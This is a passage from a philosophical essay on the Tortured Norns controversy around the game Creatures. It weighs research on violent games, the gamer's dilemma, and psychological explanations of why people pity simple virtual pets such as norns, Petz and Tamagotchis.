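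This is a very small effect. According to Scientific American, a figure of 0.08 would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. If it were a simple correlation, 52 or 53 of every 100 heavier players would end up in the more aggressive half of the group, compared with 47 or 48 of every 100 lighter players.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, drew a more sceptical conclusion from many of the same studies. They combined 28 samples, covering about 21,000 young people, and found an effect of 0.059. They had said in advance that they would treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link. That cut-off is debatable. One of the paper's reviewers argued for about 0.04, which the result would have exceeded, and another for about 0.2.

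Their comparison of better and worse studies is more informative. In an exploratory analysis, studies with more safeguards, such as independent ratings of how violent each game was, gave an effect of 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Studies that cited no research against their own hypothesis gave 0.114, while the rest gave 0.032. The effect was also slightly smaller over longer periods, which counts against the idea that players harden gradually. Ferguson is a critic of the earlier result, so this was not a neutral review, but he and his colleagues published their plan before they began.

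The reviews disagree less than this suggests. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele compared three of them and found that most of the effects were above zero but small, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*. Researchers still dispute whether such a small effect is real and, if it is, whether it matters.

Researchers also get different answers from the same data. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) found no link between violent games and aggression, but *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reports one using different measures and statistical controls.

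A dispute over violent video games is closer to Kant's argument because it concerns empathy. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) defend their two-year study of Czech adolescents against a reanalysis by Teng and Bushman. The reanalysis found one sign that playing more violent games than usual later lowered a young person's empathy. Lacko and colleagues report that this result disappeared once they accounted for initial aggression, and that aggression fell afterwards with some measures of violent play. They are defending their own work, and their results varied somewhat with the measure they used, so a small loss of empathy remains possible.

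Players' answers may also hide an effect of violent games on aggression. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *The Game Within the Game*, told some participants that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that they wanted to confirm that the games have no effect. Habitual players appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers were trying to blame games.

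Shooting armed enemies isn't much like starving a pet, either. A player who enjoys a creature's misery might become more callous than one who is trying to win, though nobody appears to have tested this. The newsgroup's fear of criminal violence has the least support. The American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression in 2015 but not to violent crime, according to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*.

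### Enjoying an image of suffering

Someone can accept that torturing norns has no effect on behaviour and still think badly of a person who enjoys it. On this view, it is a vice to enjoy suffering for its own sake, and a player who torments norns for fun has that vice because the pleasure is real, even though the suffering is only an image. A man who tortured norns every evening would have it even if he were gentle with everyone he ever met, so studies of violent games can neither support nor refute the argument.

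But horror films and murder mysteries are full of suffering, and their fans aren't usually cruel. A defender of the argument can reply that these fans enjoy something else, such as the suspense or the puzzle. Asking what would spoil the fun can help show what a player enjoys. If norns stayed silent and cheerful while they starved, a player who wanted to know how their metabolism fails would lose nothing, but one who likes to see them miserable would probably give up.

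AntiNorn is hard to classify by this test. Two of his stated reasons, seeing how the newsgroup reacted and giving breeders a challenge, don't involve enjoying a norn's misery. But he also said he really did enjoy torturing norns. He told Frauenfelder that some of the emails he got from other torturers creeped him out. He apparently found some enjoyment of norn torture disturbing, even though those people hadn't hurt anyone either if norns feel nothing.

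The player's beliefs matter too. Someone who starves a norn while thinking it feels pain is willing to cause real pain, even though the norn feels none. This is much worse than enjoying a norn's starvation while believing it is only an animation.

However, a person can have a vice without wronging anyone. Someone who secretly gloats over a friend's divorce has a nasty streak, but hasn't done anything to the friend. The argument gives Norn torturers a reason to worry about their character and other people a reason to think less of them, but it doesn't give anyone a right to make them stop.

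### Distress to owners and children

People do have a right to complain if somebody harms them, and it is wrong to cause serious distress without a good reason. The torture of Norns distressed many owners, and AntiNorn's boredom with cute websites was a weak reason for it.

Even if norns feel nothing and the injuries never happened, the owners' distress was real, just as a man's grief is real when a prankster falsely tells him that his dog has been run over. AntiNorn could have answered that the owners were mistaken about the norns, but a better answer is that almost anything people publish upsets somebody. If distress were always enough to make publishing wrong, the most easily upset readers would decide what everyone else could see.

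How people came across the site therefore matters. An owner who knew what it contained and visited anyway has little to complain about. But AntiNorn announced the site in the newsgroup to get a reaction, so the owners' distress was part of what he wanted. This makes the announcement harder to defend than the site.

Children have a stronger complaint, since they are worse at judging what will upset them and more likely to believe that norns are suffering. Eagle Woman's petition relied on this, and AntiNorn's account partly supports her. If he was right that most of the people who threatened him were children, he knew that children were seeing or hearing about his site and becoming very upset, and he kept the site up. This still falls well short of the "emotional child abuse" she alleged, because a child can be furious for an afternoon without lasting harm.

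He could also easily have put a warning on the front page or left the webring. Either step would have kept most young children from finding the pictures by accident, and adults could still have visited. Someone who strongly supported his right to publish could therefore still think he ought to have done one or the other.

The breeders who downloaded Slave may have had the best complaint. If the story about her is true, a gene they didn't know about ruined pedigree lines that had taken them weeks or months to breed. They could object even if they saw norns only as toys, just as anyone could object to receiving a disk with a virus. AntiNorn could have removed this complaint by describing the gene clearly, and breeders who liked a challenge could still have tried to cure her.

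### "It was only a game"

The simplest defence of norn torture is that nothing a player does in a game is wrong unless it hurts somebody outside the game. Torturing a norn in private hurts nobody, so it can't be wrong.

Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, raises a problem for this kind of reasoning. Murder in computer games bothers hardly anyone, and some people would say it is no worse than taking a pawn in chess, because nobody really dies. But a game in which the player sexually abused a simulated child would involve no actual child either, and most people think playing it would be wrong. People who hold both views must find a moral difference between the two cases or change their minds about one of them.

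Anyone who thinks simulated child abuse is wrong accepts that an act in a game can be wrong without a victim. AntiNorn's defenders would therefore need to show that norn torture is more like simulated murder than simulated child abuse. That isn't obvious, since Aeon's *Brutality is common in video games, but not sexual violence. Why?* (2018) lists torture among the virtual brutality that still makes people uncomfortable.

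One response is to condemn the murders too. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that simulating a wrong is itself wrong, whatever its effect on the player's character or behaviour. Starving a norn for fun would then be wrong because starving a real animal for fun is wrong. This view is consistent, but it implies that players also do wrong in many ordinary games.

*Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* takes nearly the opposite view, that people's different reactions come from conventions of taste and have no moral justification. Horror at Tortured Norns might then be like the reaction to a gory scene in a picture book, since players expected Creatures to be about raising animals. This would help explain why many players tolerated the killing of grendels, which the makers had cast as villains. But taste alone can't explain every objection, since some players worried about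 what children would see.

Another explanation is the motive people presume the player has. *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* points out that people normally find simulated child abuse repulsive in a way they don't find simulated murder, so they expect anyone who chooses to simulate child abuse to have an immoral desire. A player usually kills in a game to win or survive. Starving a norn earns no points and removes no enemy, so people suspect the player of enjoying its misery. They may be wrong about a particular player, as they perhaps were about AntiNorn.

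Ali (2015), in *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, denies that people accept all virtual murder. He distinguishes competitive games, games that tell a story, and simulations, which let players do as they like in a virtual world. Killing can be acceptable as part of a story, as it is in Homer's *Odyssey*. A simulation has no story, so what players do in it reflects what they want to do. Ali imagines the crime series Grand Theft Auto without its darkly comic plot. Players would then be robbing and murdering people purely for enjoyment, which he doesn't think would be permissible.

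Creatures had no plot and no way to win, so it was mainly a simulation in Ali's sense. By his reasoning, starving a norn for fun would be virtual torture, and impermissible. But one of his own examples, Microsoft Flight Simulator, somewhat weakens this argument. He notes that players are as free to crash stylishly as to learn to fly, yet few people would call crashing a simulated airliner for fun virtual mass murder.

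Ali could answer that this player wants a spectacular crash and isn't thinking about passengers. That seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on what the player enjoys, which turns Ali's argument into a version of the argument from character. He would not welcome this, because he says that judging virtual acts by the player's intentions alone would make the dilemma trivial.

None of this proves that starving a norn is wrong. Someone could accept virtual murder and norn torture but reject simulated child abuse because of what is distinctive about the sexual abuse of children. But Luck's problem shows that a defender of norn torture needs more of an argument than "nobody was hurt".

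### Three cases and the threats

| Argument | Slapping a norn to teach it | Starving one in private for fun | Publishing the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's argument | Probably fine | Wrong if it makes the player crueller to people, for which the evidence is weak | The same risk, plus any effect on young viewers |
| Character | Fine, unless the player enjoys the norn's distress | A vice, if the distress is what the player enjoys | The same, and worse if the player also enjoys upsetting owners |
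| Harm to other people | Fine | Fine | Wrong when it reaches people who did not choose to look |
| "Only a game" | Fine | Fine, if an act in a game needs a victim to be wrong | No defence, because the people it upsets are outside the game |

The teaching slap is the easiest case to defend, but it can still be criticized. Kant told his students that England kept butchers and surgeons off juries because they had grown used to death, so he evidently thought that even useful harm could harden people. Someone who believes that simulating a wrong is wrong would also have to ask whether hitting a real animal to train it is acceptable, and many dog owners now think it isn't.

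The arguments differ most over the player who starves a norn in private. Other people have nothing to complain about, and there is little evidence that he will become dangerous. The argument from character is the best objection to him because it doesn't rely on a doubtful prediction. But it applies only if he enjoys the norn's misery, and it supports disapproving of him but not interfering.

Most of the arguments count against publishing the pictures, but they imply different remedies. If AntiNorn had added a warning and left the webring, he would have dealt with most of the harm to children, but not with the objection to the pleasure he took in the pictures. Even taking down the whole site wouldn't have met that objection, since he could have gone on torturing norns at home.

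Threatening AntiNorn was wrong on all of these views, because he could certainly be harmed. On Kant's view, others had direct duties to him because he was a person. The sender who wrote out a detailed plan for torturing him was also dwelling on the thought of someone's suffering, which the argument from character condemns. That sender couldn't claim it was only a game.

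## Why people react to such simple creatures

Norn owners were angry over Slave and children cried over Tamagotchis, although the two kinds of creature had very little in common internally. Grand and colleagues specified a norn with about 320 interacting genes, while a Tamagotchi ran on a few counters. Petz fell between the two in complexity.

| | Norns | Petz | Tamagotchis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | About 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections, plus genes and body chemistry | Layered animation driven by goals, moods and attitudes | A few counters that run down |
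| Appearance | Furry, with big eyes and floppy ears | Cartoon dogs and cats | A few dots on a tiny black-and-white screen |
| Learning | From reward and punishment, plus simple words | Tricks, and habits shaped by treats and discipline | None, though care affects which adult appears |
| Death | Permanent, after nine hours or more of running time | None, but a neglected pet runs away for good | The pet dies or leaves, and the owner can hatch another |
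| Time invested | Hours, whenever the player likes | No upper limit, since adults stop ageing | Short bursts all day, for days or weeks |
| Typical reaction | Affection, sadness at a death, anger at torture | Affection, and worry that a pet will run away | Brief sorrow in some owners, boredom in many |

Nobody surveyed the owners of all three, so the last row is a rough impression from letters, news reports and memories. Even so, the best-known mourning was for the simplest creature, the Tamagotchi. Danielle Perren buried hers, so a creature doesn't have to be complex for people to become attached to it.

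Journalists may have heard more about grief over Tamagotchis because far more of them were sold, even if their owners were no more likely to grieve. If one buyer in a hundred grieved in each case, 20 million Tamagotchis would have produced 200,000 grieving owners, and half a million copies of Creatures only 5,000. The norns' complexity may also have kept people interested for longer. Some players were still modifying norns twenty years later, long after most Tamagotchis had been put away.

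In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Pets*, Donath identifies two advantages of key-chain pets over pets on a computer screen. Owners could hold the whole creature in their hands, and they couldn't turn it off. Her evidence is that key-chain pets were far more popular, but they were also cheap and didn't need a computer. Caitlin, the ten-year-old who cried because she couldn't have the new Petz game at home, was plainly as attached to pets on a screen as most children were to a Tamagotchi. She sold her bike and withdrew half her savings to raise the money for software that she hoped would run the game, but she still couldn't run it on her computer. The Petz designer Andrew Stern posted her letter, among others, in *Moral Treatment of Virtual Characters?* (2004) on the group blog Grand Text Auto.

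### Automatic social responses

In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond socially to machines without deciding to. For most of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive, so people never evolved a separate way of reacting to things that only seem alive. They thought everyone responds this way, whatever their age or knowledge. If they were right, a norn's cry would affect a programmer as much as a child.

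Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment that helped found the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA). In the original, a computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does, and the students did the same for the computer. The average rating was 5.6 on the machine that had taught them and 4.5 on the other, but each group had only ten students. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

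This is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to apply to everybody. The theory could still hold if people today assume that all computers are connected and so are polite to both, a possibility Heyselaar mentions. The scores fit this explanation, since 5.7 is close to what the polite group gave in 1994, but comparing students from different countries almost thirty years apart is risky.

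Age may matter too. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while people aged 43 to 51 still do. Many of the older group were probably young when virtual pets appeared, so the original owners may well have reacted automatically, even if younger adults today would not.

Heyselaar suspects that people respond this way only while a technology is new. In one study she cites, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks felt less close to it with each conversation. Novelty would help explain why the Tamagotchi craze collapsed within a year, but not why some players stayed with norns for decades.

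The larger difficulty with Reeves and Nass's theory is that an automatic response should be much the same in everyone, but reactions to virtual pets varied enormously. One Petz owner wrote that ten people gathered round her husband's laptop on a Dutch train to watch his Catz, and all walked off saying it was silly. Reeves and Nass could reply that stopping to watch a cartoon cat is itself a social response. That seems fair, but it is a much milder reaction than burying a toy or threatening a stranger. The theory is better at explaining why people flinch when a creature cries than why they still care the next day.

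### Infant-like faces and cries

The animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features make people want to look after a creature. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) gives his list as a large head, a domed forehead, big low-set eyes, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft surface and chubby cheeks. He later added clumsy movement, so players may have found a norn more endearing because it kept walking into walls. Lorenz meant the list to apply to animals as well as children. An adult robin had the proportions he described, but a golden oriole did not.

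The evidence supports some of this. In one experiment that Kawaguchi and Waller describe, researchers altered photographs of babies to give them bigger eyes, larger foreheads and smaller noses. People rated these babies as cuter and felt more inclined to look after them. Children also looked longer at photographs of dogs and cats altered in the same way. But in a study of Barbary macaques, these features did not predict how cute people found the monkeys. Eye size alone is a poor predictor of cuteness even in human babies.

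If this explanation is right, people should care most about the creatures that look most like babies. That fits the low regard for grendels, which were green and ugly. It may also fit the Tamagotchi better than one would expect, because very few dots are needed to draw a big round head with two eyes.

The appeal of a babyish face doesn't explain why an owner would refuse to replace a dead Tamagotchi. The owner could press a switch and get a hatchling, which should have been cuter than the adult it replaced. If looks were what mattered, owners should have welcomed the exchange. Perren refused it because the new pet would have been "a different thing".

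Kawaguchi and Waller say little about sounds, but they mention a suggestion that babies' voices and smells also make them seem cute. People probably respond to a cry partly because they want it to stop. Courtney Glickman, the 13-year-old who had turned off her Tamagotchi's sound, didn't seem sad when the creature left, but she may have turned off the sound because she was already bored with the toy.

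How people handled the creatures may also have affected their reactions. *Beyond the baby schema* reports in its full title that people perceive objects as cute when something is touching them. Players of Creatures and Petz stroked their animals with an on-screen hand, while Tamagotchi owners pressed buttons. If touch were very important, norns and Petz should have had an advantage over Tamagotchis.

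### Attachment through giving care

Donath mainly argues that a pet's dependence makes its owner feel responsible for it. Feeding and cleaning it become part of the owner's day, and after spending that much time on it, the owner wants it to do well. The psychologist Mark Griffiths put it more briefly in Design Week's *Friends you can count on*: "People like to be needed."

This explains the contrast between the three creatures better than automatic responses or baby faces do. A Tamagotchi needed attention all day, while a norn froze whenever its owner closed the program. It also explains why a new egg did not console owners, since they had not yet done anything for it.

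Attachment could have led children to care for their virtual pets, rather than the other way round. Children who were already fond of a Tamagotchi would have looked after it more carefully, and those who disliked it would have let it die. To find out which came first, researchers would have had to assign demanding pets to some children and undemanding ones to others, and nobody seems to have done this. Care didn't always produce affection either. Ilyssa Meren got up at four in the morning to look after her Tamagotchi, but she wanted it to die.

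Some people also became attached to creatures they took little care of. The Unwinnable essayist tortured her imitation Tamagotchi "as a sort of experiment", but cried helplessly when it left her. In a 2006 comment on Grand Text Auto, a Petz owner with more than fifty pets admits to rarely feeding them. But when visiting nephews kept throwing a timid cat around until it shook with fear, the owner was distressed and threatened to ban them from the game. Perhaps attachment depends on the time someone spends paying attention to a creature, whether or not the attention is kind. That wouldn't explain why AntiNorn's pictures upset people who had never met his norns.

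Two players were so attached to their norns that they stopped looking after them. Other Strangeness' *‘Creatures’ Was the Grown-Up Virtual Pet* describes its writer's first norn, Leia. When Leia caught a fatal disease from a grendel, the writer removed her file from the game so that she would never die. The Unwinnable essayist waited for a perfect moment in each norn's life, saved the norn to a floppy disk and hatched another egg. Years later she found the disks, each with a name and a date, and thought they looked like headstones.

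These owners seem to have wanted the norns to survive, or to avoid watching them die. If they had mainly enjoyed being needed, they would have nursed their norns to the end. The essayist decided that she had acted out of fear and had "murdered" the norns she meant to save.

### Emotion within make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton compared people's responses to fiction with children's games. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears may shriek and run when they find one, though they know it is only a stump. Walton thought that a man watching a horror film is playing a similar game. His heart pounds, but he doesn't leave the cinema or call the police. On Walton's view, the man is afraid of the monster only within the game, not literally.

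A norn or a Tamagotchi could serve the same purpose as the stump. The owner's tears would be real, but the grief would be part of a game in which the creature was alive. This explains how people could mourn a toy without believing anything false about it. It also explains the joke epitaphs, because people who are pretending can be sad and amused at once, and the treatment of grendels, which the game's makers had cast as villains.

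The makers encouraged this kind of play. According to SIGGRAPH's *Andrew Stern*, the Petz team designed its later virtual babies, Babyz, so that users could easily suspend their disbelief and feel nurturing towards them. In the discussion on Grand Text Auto, Stern says that if he treats a character badly when it feels alive to him, he will feel immoral, even though he has harmed nobody. He says he would sometimes want to do it anyway to test his own limits, much as he might choose to watch a difficult film. The same defence could apply to at least some of what AntiNorn did.

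However, Walton's filmgoer stays in his seat, while norn players acted outside the game against a real person, signing petitions, complaining to AntiNorn's web host and threatening him. A defender of Walton could reply that AntiNorn had spoiled their game, and that people feel real anger at someone who stamps on a sandcastle. This explains many of the objections, but it fits less well with the threat from someone who wanted AntiNorn to learn how norns "feel", unless the sender was still pretending while writing it.

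People can also normally stop a game of make-believe. Stern predicted that people would believe without effort in a character that moved fluidly, remembered its user and seemed to have a will of its own, and that they would need effort to stop believing. If so, Reeves and Nass describe the experience better than Walton does. Norns and Tamagotchis were much cruder than the characters Stern had in mind, so pretending probably played a larger part with them.

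Donath points out that it also matters whether people call the creature a pet or a game. Someone who leaves a dinner to tend to a game seems obsessive, but someone who leaves to look after a pet seems responsible. A child who thought of a Tamagotchi as a pet rather than a game would therefore have had an extra reason to feel guilty when it died.

### A considered belief that the creature has a mind

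Perhaps people objected to cruelty simply because they had thought about it and concluded that the creatures could feel. In that case, whether people objected to norn torture should have depended on whether they believed norns had feelings. Players who changed their minds about this after learning how a norn worked should have changed their reactions too.

Some players clearly did reason this way, but people's reactions often didn't match their beliefs. Perren knew that her feelings about her Tamagotchi sounded stupid, and the children who held a Furby upside down were reluctant to go on before they had decided whether it was afraid. The blogger at Abnormal Diversity, by contrast, believed that norns suffered under torture but defended torturing them anyway.

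Grendels are the hardest case for this explanation. They had the same kind of simulated brain and body chemistry as norns, and the two were similar enough for a player to crossbreed them. Anyone who concluded from the biology that norns could suffer should have been about as worried about grendels, but many players weren't.

The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* summarises a 2022 study in which Kun Xu, Xiaobei Chen and Luling Huang asked people about technologies ranging from books and televisions to smart speakers. Unreflective responses accounted for more of people's social reactions than a sincere belief that the object had human characteristics. But Norn owners, who spent weeks raising their creatures from eggs, had far more time to form such a belief than the study's participants did, and more reason to want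 to.

### Players who knew the biology

Norn players are a good test of all these explanations because many of them understood the creatures well. According to How We Get To Next's *Robots vs Animals*, young players researched cures for virtual diseases, ran breeding experiments and published papers. AntiNorn kept making norns ill even though he knew that their illnesses were sets of numbers. At least some of the people who felt sorry for Slave knew this too, because anyone who nursed her back to health had to understand what was in her blood.

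The rescuers understood how norns worked and still pitied them, which suggests that pity didn't come only from misunderstanding. AntiNorn also had technical knowledge, but any pity he felt wasn't strong enough to stop his cruelty. No one measured whether experts pitied norns less than other players did.

Reeves and Nass would expect players' knowledge to make no difference, so they can explain the rescuers but not AntiNorn. Make-believe can explain both. Knowing that an actor is unhurt doesn't ruin a play, and two people who know the same facts about a norn can still play different games with it, one as a nurse and the other as a villain. Different beliefs can also explain both, since two players could agree about a norn's chemistry but disagree about whether it felt pain.

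Knowing how the creatures worked may even have strengthened some objections. A norn breeder could watch the pain level rise, whereas a Tamagotchi owner who looked inside would have found nothing resembling an injury.

Studying how a virtual pet works can also be a way of being fond of it. VICE reports that Natalie Silvanovich, a security engineer, tracked her Tamagotchi's behaviour on graph paper with a friend when she was a child. As an adult, she extracted the program from newer models to find out what determined the character a pet became. She found that she could control many outcomes, but that others were random. VICE counts her among the toy's most loyal fans, even though she knew how simple its program was.

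Some players may have objected for reasons unrelated to what a norn felt. A contributor to the Grand Text Auto discussion who builds AI systems compares hurting a virtual character with burning a flag. People get upset about a burning flag without thinking that it hurts the flag. An expert breeder could have hated Tortured Norns as a similar insult to something the whole community cared about.

### Whether the reactions are evidence of feeling

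Many players felt strongly that something bad was happening to a tortured norn. People often trust this kind of intuition about animals, and it is reasonable to ask whether they should trust it at all with norns.

A reaction is evidence that a creature feels something only if people would be more likely to have the reaction when the creature feels than when it doesn't. In odds, this comes to:

*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the reaction if it feels ÷ chance of the reaction if it doesn't)*

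Suppose a toymaker connects a whimper to a tilt sensor, and 80 per cent of people who hear it pity the toy. The sensor would set off the same whimper whether or not the toy felt anything, so the chance of pity is 80 per cent either way. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so people's pity doesn't change the odds that the toy feels anything, however many of them share it.

A dog's yelp is better evidence of pain than a toy's cry, because no toymaker put it there. Dogs have nervous systems like ours and yelp when injured, so people who pity a yelping dog tend to be responding to a real injury. Even so, the case that the dog feels pain rests more on its body and behaviour than on anyone's pity.

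Norns fall between the dog and the toy. A norn's cry accompanied a real change in its chemistry, so a player who pitied it was usually right that its pain level had gone up. But the designers decided which expression and sound went with which chemical. Lady Marava changed these pairings in her Confused Norns, which looked shocked when they were content, so a kind player would have pitied them when nothing was wrong.

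People also saw things in the creatures that nobody had put there. Frank and colleagues write that some children's letters described feelings and complex behaviour that were not in Petz at all. Grand and colleagues saw norns chase each other in what looked like "unrequited love", but admit that they couldn't tell how much of this came from the observer. The Unwinnable essayist remembers reading in *Wired* about a norn that starved to death because it wouldn't leave its dead companion, a story she calls apocryphal. Even if it happened, devotion probably wasn't the reason, because norns sometimes failed to eat in ordinary circumstances.

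Someone who has watched a norn for weeks may have a better basis for an intuition than someone who has seen one picture. The AI builder on Grand Text Auto didn't believe Parry, an early program that imitated a paranoid person, when it produced sentences about being afraid. He would start to be unsure if the fear changed the program's behaviour in lasting and varied ways, as it does in humans and other animals. A patient norn owner could see that a slap changed what the norn did at its next meal. That is stronger evidence than Parry's sentences, but it shows only that norns learn.

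A lack of pity is equally weak evidence that a creature doesn't suffer. If a player had edited a norn's genes so that it never cried or looked unhappy, a slap would still have raised its pain level, but fewer people would have minded. People respond to faces and voices much like their own, so a creature could also suffer in a way that no human recognises. Players who rescued norns but didn't care about dying grendels had no evidence that grendels felt less. If a slap hurts a norn, it very probably hurts a grendel too.
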